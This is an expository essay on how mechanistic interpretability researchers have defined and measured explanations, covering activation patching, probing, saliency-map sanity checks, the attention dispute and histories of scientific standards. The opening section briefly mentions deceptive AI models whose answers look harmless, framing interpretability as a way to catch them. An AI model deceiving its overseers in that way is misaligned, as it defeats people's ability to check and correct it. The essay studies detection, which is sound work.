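# How mechanistic interpretability did and did not agree on definitions and measures of success

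## What interpretability researchers try to explain

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computation. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not write down what the network learns, which is stored in a very large collection of numbers that nobody can simply read. Researchers in this field look for the parts of a trained network that produce a given behaviour, then change those parts to check whether the behaviour changes. Many of them hope to make AI safer, for example by catching a deceptive model whose answers look harmless. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the step from understanding a model to making it safer remains largely untested. Testing that step requires some agreement on what an explanation is and how to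 recognise a good one, and researchers have argued about both since the mid-2010s.

### Inside a neural network

A neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. During training, a program adjusts the weights little by little to bring the network's outputs closer to a target. After training, the weights normally stay the same, but the numbers the network computes along the way, called activations, depend on the input.

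A toy network makes the later ideas easy to check by hand. It computes two activations, *a* and *b*, from each input and outputs 2*a* + *b*. If both activations are 1, the output is 3.

Modern language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads read from these lists and carry information between positions in the text. Blocks of neurons called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position. Every component adds its result to the residual stream, so researchers can ask how much each one contributed, just as they can split the toy network's 3 into 2 from *a* and 1 from *b*.

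Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond strongly to several things a person would consider unrelated. Researchers therefore often look for features, which are units of meaning that may span many neurons. In the toy network, a feature might correspond to a combination, such as a high *a* with a low *b*. According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because a network represents more features than it has neurons by making the features overlap. Barez and colleagues still treat this as a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have more neurons than they need. They also complain that the literature uses the words "feature" and "concept" inconsistently.

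A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say performs a particular task. In the toy network, the circuit consists of *a*, *b* and their connections to the output. A well-known circuit in real models continues repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, a model should predict C. One attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C contains information about B. At the second B, another head, called the induction head, uses that information to attend to C and makes the model more likely to predict it. Researchers first identified this mechanism in a small transformer with two layers of attention heads, and it is more complicated in larger models.

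### Changing an activation to see what happens

The toy network's formula shows which parts matter, but a large model has no formula short enough to help, so researchers intervene on the model. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation with a reference value, often zero. On the input where *a* and *b* are both 1, the toy network outputs 3. Setting *a* to zero lowers the output to 1, and setting *b* to zero lowers it to 2.

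Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one activation with the saved one, and checks whether the model is now more likely to answer "Paris". Repeating this for every activation of interest shows where the model handles the landmark. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so the comparison holds those facts constant, whereas ablation removes everything the activation carried.

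For the toy network, call the first input clean, and add a corrupted input on which *a* is 0 and *b* is 1.

| Run | *a* | *b* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Corrupted input | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted input with the clean *a* | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Corrupted input with the clean *b* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean input with the corrupted *a* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean input with *b* set to zero | 1 | 0 | 2 |

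Copying the clean *a* into the corrupted run restores the output of 3. Copying *b* does nothing because *b* is 1 in both runs, even though the output depends on *b*. Patching finds only what differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, one about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden, that each ask which country the person leads. Patching between them finds components that deal with the person but misses any that represent the fact that the answer should be a country.

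The choice of reference value can also hide *b*. Some researchers replace an activation with its average over a set of inputs, arguing that zero has no special meaning inside a network. The average of *b* over these two inputs is 1, so replacing *b* with its average leaves the output at 3, whereas replacing it with zero lowers the output to 2.

The direction of the copying matters too. Patching from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching the other way tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain it. In the toy network, *a* passes both tests because the output is a plain sum. If the output were instead 1 only when *a* and *b* are both 1, and the corrupted input set both to 0, restoring *a* alone would leave the output at 0, while corrupting *a* alone would change it from 1 to 0. If either activation were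 enough by itself, restoring *a* would return the output to 1, and corrupting *a* alone would not change it.

Some transformers have backup heads, which take over a task when researchers disable the head that normally performs it. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that backup restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so a head can matter a great deal and still look fairly unimportant when researchers remove it.

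Researchers must also decide what to measure at the output. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. A component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda mostly trust the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong answer, and advise comparing several measures.

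### Information that is present and information that is used

The toy network could also have a third activation, *c*, which equals 1 when the input is a question and 0 otherwise, while the output remains 2*a* + *b*. To find out whether the network detects questions, a researcher can collect its activations on many inputs, label each input, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the activations. The probe will score 100 per cent because *c* is one of the activations it receives. But if the researcher sets *c* to zero on the clean input, the output is still 3. The network contains the information that the input is a question but does not use it to produce its output.

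In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to 2015 work on word representations and attributes its weakness to its design. Researchers train the model on one task and the probe on another, and training the probe involves no check on what the model was doing. Early studies largely assumed that the model used whatever the probe could find.

Later experiments made it hard to assume that a model uses every property a probe can predict from its activations. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task, but probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. Elazar and colleagues, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), reasoned that if a model uses a property such as part of speech, removing it from the activations should harm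 performance. They found that removing a property sometimes did little harm even when probes could predict it very well. But Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) improved a language model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects by using a probe to adjust its activations, so at least some probes find what a model uses.

A probe's score can also depend more on the probe than on the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned labels at random, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising them. Nonlinear probes tended to score only slightly better on real labels than on random ones, which suggests that memorising explained part of their success. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats a failed probe as poor evidence that the information is absent, since a different probe might have succeeded. Few researchers still dispute the distinction between available information and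 causal use, which *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes as well established.

Ablation does not fully establish whether a network uses a piece of information either. In the toy network, it gives the correct result for *c*, as the formula confirms. But suppose the network kept a spare copy of *a* and always used the larger of the two. Setting *a* to zero would then change nothing, although the network relies on what *a* represents. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that when performance survives the removal of information in amnesic probing, the model may have ignored that information or had another route to it. For some purposes, it is enough to know that the information is present. An alarm that detects a warning sign in a model's activations can work whether or not the model acts on that sign.

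### The starting position in 2016 and 2017

The argument over definitions is older than most of these experiments. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers routinely called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and concluded that the word covered several different ideas. Lipton argued that people ask for an interpretation when a model's test score leaves out something they care about. For example, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk, which the data supported because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to treat first would have taken away the care that had lowered these patients' risk.

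Lipton separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanations, which people add afterwards. Transparency came in three forms:

- **Simulatability**: a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step in a reasonable time. The toy network passes easily.
- **Decomposability**: every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The toy network passes for *c*, but not for *a* and *b*, which so far stand for nothing in particular.
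- **Algorithmic transparency**: people understand the training procedure, for instance because they can prove that it reaches a unique solution. Such proofs exist for linear models, and Lipton noted that modern deep learning had no equivalent.

These definitions undercut the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A linear model with very many inputs is not simulatable, and one with elaborately engineered inputs is not decomposable. Even a readable weight can mislead, because its sign can depend on which other inputs the model has. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age or immune deficiency.

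Post-hoc explanations include written justifications, similar past cases, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most influence the output. Their advantage is that they don't require a simpler model. Lipton worried that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy people may produce ones that are plausible but misleading. This concern later developed into the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Lipton recommended that anyone who claims interpretability choose a definition and show that the model or the explanation meets it.

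In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand, but conceded that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive. They objected that researchers relied on "you'll know it when you see it" as evidence of interpretability, and proposed three levels of evaluation instead.

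Application-grounded evaluation involves real users and real tasks. Doctors might diagnose patients with the help of a system's explanations, and researchers would compare the benefit with that of human-written explanations. Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, so that researchers can recruit members of the public. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or use an explanation to predict the model's output. A participant who knows that the toy network computes "twice *a* plus *b*" will predict 3 for the clean input, while one who knows only that "the output depends on *a*" will not. Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces people with a proxy measure, such as how few inputs a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model in question. They listed as an open problem which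 proxies suit which real tasks. They suggested answering this by filling in a large grid of tasks and methods, but acknowledged that this would be expensive because every cell requires a test in a real application. Until then, they asked researchers to match the claims in a paper to the level at which they had evaluated the work.

Activation patching does not fit neatly into this scheme. It involves no people, which would place it at the functional level, but it tests whether the explanation is true of the model, which none of the three levels directly tests. Suppose that in some dataset *b* is always 1, and *a* is 1 for every question and 0 for everything else. The explanation "the output is higher for questions because the network detects questions with *c*" would let participants predict every output correctly, so it would pass a human-grounded test. But setting *c* to zero would show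 that the explanation is wrong.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) find that researchers still define "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently and disagree on whom explanations are for and how to measure success. They want to replace much of post-hoc explanation, so their judgment is perhaps harsher than most. But Barez and colleagues, who are far more sympathetic to their own field, also report that mechanistic interpretability lacks standard evaluation and that its methods use incompatible metrics.

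Three questions have remained open throughout, and all of them arise even for the toy network. The first is what counts as an explanation. Candidates include the formula 2*a* + *b*, a list of the parts that matter, and a sentence about what *a* and *b* stand for. The second is what makes an explanation faithful. The formula matches the network on the clean and corrupted inputs, and patching confirms the role of *a* in the difference between them, but neither result shows whether the formula holds when *a* is 5. The third is when researchers may say that they understand a model. Someone could test the formula on every available input, find no error, and still not know what *a* means.

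## How sciences cooperate with and without shared definitions

Like interpretability researchers, scientists in other fields have argued for years about their main terms. Sociologists, historians and philosophers have studied how those scientists still get work done, and when the lack of agreement holds them back. Most of this research consists of detailed histories of single cases, so it is better at showing what can happen than how often it does.

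### Boundary objects in a zoology museum

Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1908 and chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell as its first director. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) used letters and field notebooks to study how the museum worked over its first three decades. It depended on people who wanted different things from the same animal specimens. Star and Griesemer rejected the common belief that scientists cooperate because nature forces them to agree.

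| Group | What they wanted | What they contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Grinnell and other biologists | Evidence about how environments drive evolution | Collecting methods, theories and scientific standing |
| Alexander | A record of California's disappearing wildlife | Money, daily management and over 20,000 specimens |
| Amateur collectors | Conservation, time outdoors and a part in science | Specimens and field notes |
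| Trappers | Money, or information about hunting | Animals that were rare or hard to catch |
| University administrators | Funding and prestige | A place on the campus |

Grinnell thought that Darwin had said too little about how changes in the environment drive natural selection. To fill the gap, he needed to compare the species living in each place with its temperature, rainfall and vegetation, so an animal was of little use to him unless he knew where and when it was caught. Trappers could sell a skin without that information. Alexander complained to Grinnell that trappers kept breaking skulls by hitting the animals on the head and were annoyed by the extra care the museum demanded in skinning.

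Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success partly to standard methods. Collectors numbered their specimens in a single series, recorded the location down to the altitude and county, and described the habitat in a notebook with a fixed format. The rules covered how to collect but not why, so an amateur with no opinion about evolution could follow them and a biologist could still use the results decades later. Grinnell could not make the rules too demanding, because the collectors also had to camp in the wilderness, catch the animals and negotiate with farmers.

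The rest of the explanation is what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to adapt to its own needs, but stable enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing. The groups leave it loosely defined when they use it together, and each defines it more tightly for its own work. The museum had four types:

- **Repositories** are ordered collections, such as the museum's store of specimens, from which each group can take what it needs.
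- **Ideal types** are simplified descriptions that fit no single case exactly. The idea of a species let amateurs and professionals discuss the same animals, although no specimen matched it perfectly.
- **Coincident boundaries** have the same outline but different contents. Collectors' maps of California showed campsites and trails, while biologists filled in the same outline with ecological "life zones".
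- **Standardized forms** let people at scattered sites record the same information in the same way.

The museum's members agreed on a good deal, though scholars often sum up the study as showing that cooperation does not require consensus. They all followed the collecting rules or sold to people who did, and most of them wanted to preserve California's wildlife. Those who did not share that goal, including the trappers and the administrators, took part for money. Star and Griesemer acknowledge that they tell Grinnell's and Alexander's stories much more fully than the collectors', partly because the central archives hold the administrators' papers. The case supports the fairly modest conclusion that people can cooperate while disagreeing about what a specimen is for if they agree on how to record it.

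The idea of a boundary object became so popular that scholars applied it to almost anything people interpreted in different ways. Star objected to this in *This is Not a Boundary Object* (2010). Its French version, *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, lists three components of the original idea: people interpret the object differently, it fits the way the groups organise their information and work, and they move back and forth between a loose shared version and more precise local ones. Star complained that most later users had kept only the first component, and added that the term is not useful at every scale. By this stricter standard, Lipton's finding that "interpretability" had several meanings is not enough to make the word a boundary object. Groups would also have to use it, or something it refers to, in work they do together.

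### Standardized packages in cancer research

If every group can adapt an object to its own needs, the groups may never settle any facts about it. The sociologist Joan Fujimura studied a case in which many laboratories did converge. Before the mid-1970s, immunologists, geneticists, virologists and others studied cancer with their own methods, and none of them could test theories of cancer at the molecular level. In 1973 molecular biologists combined DNA from two very different species, and by 1977 they could copy genes inside bacteria and read the genes' sequences much faster than before.

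*The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (Fujimura, 1988) describes how researchers combined these techniques with the oncogene theory, which holds that certain normal genes can turn into genes that cause cancer. A laboratory that adopted this package got a research question and the tools to answer it. Fujimura called such questions "doable", which mattered to scientists who had to show results before their grants ran out. One tumour virologist told Fujimura that funders would reject anyone who warned them not to expect progress within five years.

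The package spread quickly. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded 54 oncogene projects with $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 projects with $103.2 million in 1987. Some of that growth may come from relabelling, since the NIH only created the category in 1983. But NIH support for genetic manipulation in cancer research also rose, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987.

By 1984, according to Fujimura, researchers were joining mainly because so many others had joined. That year, the journal *Science* still described the evidence that oncogenes cause human cancers as circumstantial. The theory later held up well, and doctors now treat one form of leukaemia with a drug that blocks the product of an oncogene. But many laboratories had committed themselves before they had such evidence, so the spread of the package in the 1980s shows only that it was convenient.

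In a 1992 chapter, Fujimura named this combination a standardized package and compared it with boundary objects. "Gene" and "cancer" were still loose enough for different groups to use in their own ways, but the shared techniques limited what each word could mean in practice. Laboratories had less freedom, but others could check and build on their results.

### Trading zones, boundary-work and paradigms

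In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison described the theorists, experimenters and instrument builders of twentieth-century physics as separate cultures, each with its own skills and its own ideas of a good argument. He compared them to peoples who trade with each other. Such peoples can agree on the terms of an exchange even if they disagree about what the goods mean, and they often develop a simplified common language, called a pidgin, which may grow into a full language. Galison called the places where scientists cooperate in a similar way "trading zones".

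One of Galison's examples is the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by simulating many random events. Designers of nuclear weapons developed it in the 1940s for equations that were too hard to solve directly. Physicists, mathematicians and statisticians could discuss how to generate random numbers or reduce errors without sharing the rest of their training, and some people eventually specialised in simulation. Cooperating in a trading zone therefore takes more work than sharing a boundary object, because its members have to build a new vocabulary together. Grinnell's collectors could fill in their notebooks without learning any of his vocabulary.

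Scientists also argue about definitions to decide who belongs. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this boundary-work in a 1983 article, using the Victorian physicist John Tyndall as an example. To distinguish science from religion, Tyndall stressed that it was practical and relied on observation, but to distinguish it from engineering, he stressed that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake. Both descriptions were partly true, and each helped to win authority or money from a different rival. If a dispute over a word is about status or funding, a better definition is unlikely to end it. Not every boundary is arbitrary, though, because people may also exclude a method after finding that it doesn't work.

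In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn gave a different account of what holds a science together. He used "paradigm" in several senses, one of which is an achievement that a community takes as a model for further work. In the early eighteenth century, electrical researchers from competing schools each began their books by rebuilding the subject from its foundations. After Benjamin Franklin's work gave most of them a common starting point, they could take the basics for granted and investigate smaller puzzles in much more detail, which Kuhn called "normal science".

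Kuhn pointed out that scientists can agree on an achievement as a model for further work without agreeing on how to interpret it or what rules it follows. A field could therefore have a paradigm without shared definitions of its main terms. The disadvantage is that scientists working within a paradigm tend to treat awkward results as unsolved puzzles or somebody's mistake, and may take a long time to question the paradigm itself.

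### What standards and benchmarks cost

*A World of Standards but not a Standard World* (Timmermans and Epstein, 2010) defines standardization as creating uniformity across time and space through agreed rules, and divides standards into four kinds. Design standards specify the features of a product, such as the width of a railway track. Terminological standards fix the meaning of words, as the International Classification of Diseases does. Performance standards set a required outcome, such as the highest acceptable rate of complications after an operation. Procedural standards list the steps to follow. A field can have one kind without the others. Berkeley's museum had strict procedural standards but no agreed theory, and interpretability researchers could agree on how to run activation patching without agreeing on what an explanation is.

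Shared standards can prevent errors like the mismatch between metric and imperial units that lost NASA a $125 million Mars orbiter in 1999. But the people who set standards do not always choose the best option. Companies, governments, professional bodies and activists all take part, and the result may be a compromise, the preference of the strongest party or what most people already do. Once people have built their tools and habits around a standard, it is hard to change. Timmermans and Epstein cite the QWERTY keyboard as a standard that survived despite its clumsy design.

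A standard can harm the people it fits badly. By the 1980s, American health advocates were complaining that medical researchers treated a white, middle-aged man as the standard human, which left doctors with poorer evidence about how drugs affected everyone else. The reforms that followed required researchers to include more groups and to compare results by sex, race and age, which created new standard categories.

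People can also meet a standard without achieving its purpose. By 2006 more than 775,000 firms held certificates for ISO 9000, an international standard for managing quality. Many Japanese companies paid for the audit as marketing and did not change how they managed. Counting certificates would therefore have overestimated how widely good management had spread.

Timmermans and Epstein report that loose standards sometimes work better than rigid ones because users can adapt them. For example, cancer doctors switched between research protocols according to what each patient seemed to need. Too much flexibility causes trouble, however. In the 1980s the operating system UNIX looked like an obvious standard for computers, but designers produced so many versions that software written for one might not run on another.

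Machine learning is a closer comparison, because its researchers replaced an argument about definitions with benchmark scores. A benchmark consists of a task, a dataset and a way of scoring results. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces how benchmarks changed AI research up to 2021, using 45 interviews, historical archives and 90,000 papers.

From the 1950s to the 1980s, AI researchers could not agree on what intelligence was. John McCarthy thought it depended on formal logic, Marvin Minsky on interactions between many simple modules, and Frank Rosenblatt on networks of artificial neurons. Each school demonstrated its ideas on small artificial problems, and the schools had no common way to tell whose approach was better. McCarthy later regretted that they had become "separate empires". When researchers failed to deliver what they had promised, they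 lost much of their funding.

In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at the US military research agency DARPA, proposed a competition in speech recognition. Teams would transcribe recordings they had not seen before, the most accurate would win a grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules. The next year, it won decisively. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", and years of debate had not settled which approach worked better. The competition settled it with a crude score that ignored meaning and counted every word equally.

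Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks later narrowed machine learning research. Early papers often included a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which gave researchers a reason to develop methods that needed less data. Tables that listed only accuracy largely replaced those graphs. After a neural network won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, publications on neural networks rose sharply while work on other methods stagnated. When researchers needed a record score to publish in the best venues, the safest plan was to slightly modify the current best model. Accuracy improved quickly, but researchers gave less attention to simplicity, efficiency and explainability.

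*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that because deep learning was so opaque, researchers found it harder to judge by slower means such as peer review and relied even more on benchmarks.

It is hard to say how much benchmarks contributed to this narrowing. Koch and Peterson also point to graphics processors, large datasets and technology companies' money. Researchers may also have dropped the other methods because those methods were worse. Koch and Peterson think nobody can say whether such a monoculture is better or worse for knowledge overall.

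Benchmarks have also worked better than statistical theory suggested. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, machine learning researchers put test data on the internet, although statisticians advised keeping it locked away. People who check their scores repeatedly risk adapting their models to one particular test, yet the field still made rapid progress.

*On Benchmarks* warns that without a benchmark, researchers can choose a convenient sample, leave out failed attempts and avoid comparing their method with others. Its examples come from social science, where a measure that works in one place or period may fail in another, but the same problems can arise in other fields.

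### In defence of loose and multiple concepts

Some historians and philosophers think imprecise concepts can be useful in themselves, not just tolerable until better ones are found. In *Toward a History of Epistemic Things* (1997), Rheinberger studied the laboratory of Paul Zamecnik, whose group moved from cancer research to studying how cells make proteins. Along the way they came across a kind of RNA, now called transfer RNA, that they had not been looking for and could not at first explain. Rheinberger calls objects like this "epistemic things", which are necessarily vague while scientists are still finding out what they are. A strict definition at the start could only have described what the group already knew.

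Rheinberger later made a similar argument about the gene. Early geneticists inferred genes from patterns of inheritance without knowing what they were made of. Molecular biologists came to think of a gene as a stretch of DNA that codes for a protein, and then discovered that such stretches can be interrupted or overlap. Researchers in different branches of biology still mean somewhat different things by the word. Rheinberger thought this looseness had helped them connect their work, and saw no need for a single definition as long as each group could make its own meaning precise enough for its experiments.

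In *Is Water H2O?* (2012), the philosopher Hasok Chang went further, arguing that science benefits from keeping several systems of ideas and methods in use at once. If one fails, another may succeed, and people can combine them. Satellite navigation, for instance, uses Newtonian mechanics for the orbits, quantum physics for the atomic clocks and relativity to correct the clocks. He even claimed that eighteenth-century chemists gave up too soon on phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released. Critics such as the philosopher Martin Kusch have disputed that reading of the history.

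Early AI is a difficult case for pluralism. Researchers pursued many rival approaches but rarely learned from each other until DARPA made them compete on the same recordings. This suggests that variety is worth much less when researchers work in isolation. It does not refute Chang's argument, because he counts interaction between systems as one of the main benefits of having several.

### Tests for the disputes in interpretability

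These histories suggest some ways to judge whether disagreement has helped or hindered a field. It is likely to have helped, or at least done little harm, if:

- groups used each other's results, as Grinnell used the collectors' specimens;
- methods travelled between groups, as recombinant DNA techniques did;
- rival approaches exposed each other's errors, as the statistical models exposed the weakness of hand-written rules.

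Disagreement over definitions has probably hindered progress if nobody could compare results, if researchers unknowingly repeated each other's work, or if failures went unnoticed. Since nobody can rerun a field's history with different definitions, the best evidence is specific events, such as a result that another group reused or an error that stayed hidden for years. The same dispute can also help progress in one way and hinder it in another.

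Suppose two groups ablate *b* in the toy network from the previous section, which outputs 2*a* + *b*. The first group sets *b* to zero, which lowers the output on the clean input. The second replaces *b* with its average, which leaves the output unchanged. If both groups report only that they "ablated *b*", their results seem to contradict each other. If they also report the value they used, readers can see that they ran different tests, and the second group can run the first group's test on its own network to find the effect of *b* that averaging missed.

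A field can also adopt a standard too early. Suppose all interpretability researchers had agreed from the start to ablate by averaging and to rank explanations by how well they predicted the results. On the clean and corrupted inputs, an explanation that ignored *b* and gave the output as 2*a* + 1 would get a perfect score. Everyone's results would be comparable, but researchers would have little reason to try zero ablation and discover that the output depends on *b*. A poor proxy measure becomes more dangerous as more people build their work around it. This matters for interpretability because researchers have often had to choose a measure, and in some cases a common benchmark, before they knew what a correct explanation would look like.

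## Attention and saliency maps: when is an explanation faithful?

In the late 2010s, researchers often explained a neural network's decision by highlighting parts of its input. Saliency maps highlighted pixels in an image, and attention weights highlighted words in a text. Many researchers found these explanations convincing, but when some of them checked whether the explanations were faithful to the model, they found no agreed way to tell.

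### Saliency maps and random weights

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient for each pixel, which is how much the score for the predicted class would change if that pixel changed very slightly. If *a* and *b* were the inputs of the toy network, which outputs 2*a* + *b*, their gradients would be 2 and 1. Gradients of real images tend to look noisy, so researchers developed cleaner-looking variants. One, guided backpropagation, works backwards from the network's output and discards negative values on the way.

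In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and redrew its saliency map. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that shows what the trained network learned should change a lot. In the toy network, replacing the weights 2 and 1 with −1 and 3 changes the gradients to −1 and 3, so the gradient passes this test.

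They ran this test on the image classifier Inception v3, randomising its weights block by block from the output end, and on smaller networks that recognised digits and clothing. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images. If its saliency maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot explain how images relate to their labels.

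| Method | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change in each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Broad regions, from gradients at the last convolutional layer | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient without the negative values | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Gradients multiplied by pixel values, roughly speaking | Mixed |

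In the mixed cases, randomising the weights scrambled which pixels counted for or against the prediction, but a person could still make out the bird because the gradient was multiplied by the pixel values. In an image of a white digit on a black background, for example, the background pixels are 0, so their product with the gradient is 0 whatever the weights are, and the shape of the digit remains visible.

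The maps from guided backpropagation also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues warned that a person who sees the outline of a bird may take it as confirmation that the classifier relied on the bird.

Passing the test is weak evidence, however, because it shows only that a map depends on the weights, and a map that used them in a completely wrong way would also pass. Failing may also be weaker evidence than it seems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When an image contains only one object, a good map of almost any network will highlight that object, so the study used images with several objects and trained different networks to rely on different ones, such as a shape or a digit. Guided backpropagation then highlighted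 the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed. The study concluded that these tests gave no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation, and pointed out that nobody knows what the correct saliency map looks like.

### The attention dispute

The attention dispute of 2019 mostly concerned recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. A recurrent network reads a text in order and computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. The attention mechanism gives each hidden state a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the final layer makes its prediction from the weighted average. Suppose a model classifies a film review as negative, and the word "waste" has by far the largest weight. The dispute was about whether that weight shows that the model made its prediction because of "waste".

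Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights faithfully explained a model's predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

To test the first expectation, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, and compared the rankings with a coefficient that is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. Across datasets and classes, the average coefficient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for recurrent networks, and from 0.48 to 0.84 for simpler models that processed each word separately. They suspected that recurrent networks had lower coefficients because their hidden states mix information from many words. The hidden state for "was" may contain information about "waste", so a large attention weight on it does not mean that the word "was"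 mattered.

They tested the second expectation by overwriting the attention weights. In one negative review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the prediction essentially unchanged, and shuffling the weights at random changed it by a median of only 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, they found weights almost as different as the measure allowed. Detecting diabetes in hospital records was an exception. When the patient had diabetes, a few words usually indicated it, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

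Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the overwritten weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had invented new weights separately for every text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Even if other weights lead to the same prediction, the original ones may still be *an* explanation, though not the only one.

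Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They gave every word the same weight to see whether the model needed attention at all. On two news datasets it hardly did, with accuracy scores (F1, where 1 is perfect) of 0.960 instead of 0.964 and 0.934 instead of 0.942. They dropped these datasets, since attention cannot explain much in a model that works as well without it.
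- **Different random starts.** They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point, to see how much attention varies anyway. For records of patients without diabetes it varied a lot, which made the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace had found there less surprising.
- **Weights as a guide.** They gave the attention weights to a simple network that saw each word in isolation. On the diabetes task it scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights.
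- **A trained adversary.** They trained a single model to match the original's predictions on all texts while using attention weights as different as possible.

On film reviews, the adversary matched the original model's accuracy with clearly different attention, though the difference was less extreme than in the earlier experiments. But the simple network mostly performed poorly when given the adversary's weights, scoring only 0.503 on the diabetes task. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the original weights capture something about which words matter that an adversary cannot easily fake.

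Much of the disagreement was about the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether the explanation must be faithful or only plausible. If it only has to be plausible, the existence of other explanations doesn't count against it, and the obvious test is to ask people, which neither team did. If it has to be faithful, it matters that a model can reach the same prediction with very different attention, and Wiegreffe and Pinter warned researchers against treating attention as the one true explanation. The teams also disagreed about whether attention weights that no trained model produces count as evidence. The trained adversary partly settled this second question, which better definitions would not have done.

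Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, took a middle position. When they changed the attention weights of trained text classifiers, larger weights tended to have larger effects, but gradients often predicted those effects better. They called attention a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

The dispute was probably good for the field. Jain and Wallace had released their code, which Wiegreffe and Pinter used to reproduce their results and build new tests. Jain and Wallace revised their paper after an early version of the criticism appeared as a blog post. By the end, both teams accepted that attention agreed poorly with gradients in these models and that very different attention weights could support the same prediction.

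### Faithful, plausible and somewhere in between

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, thought that researchers kept confusing faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and they considered this dangerous. If a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reasonable-sounding explanation unrelated to the model's reasoning, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

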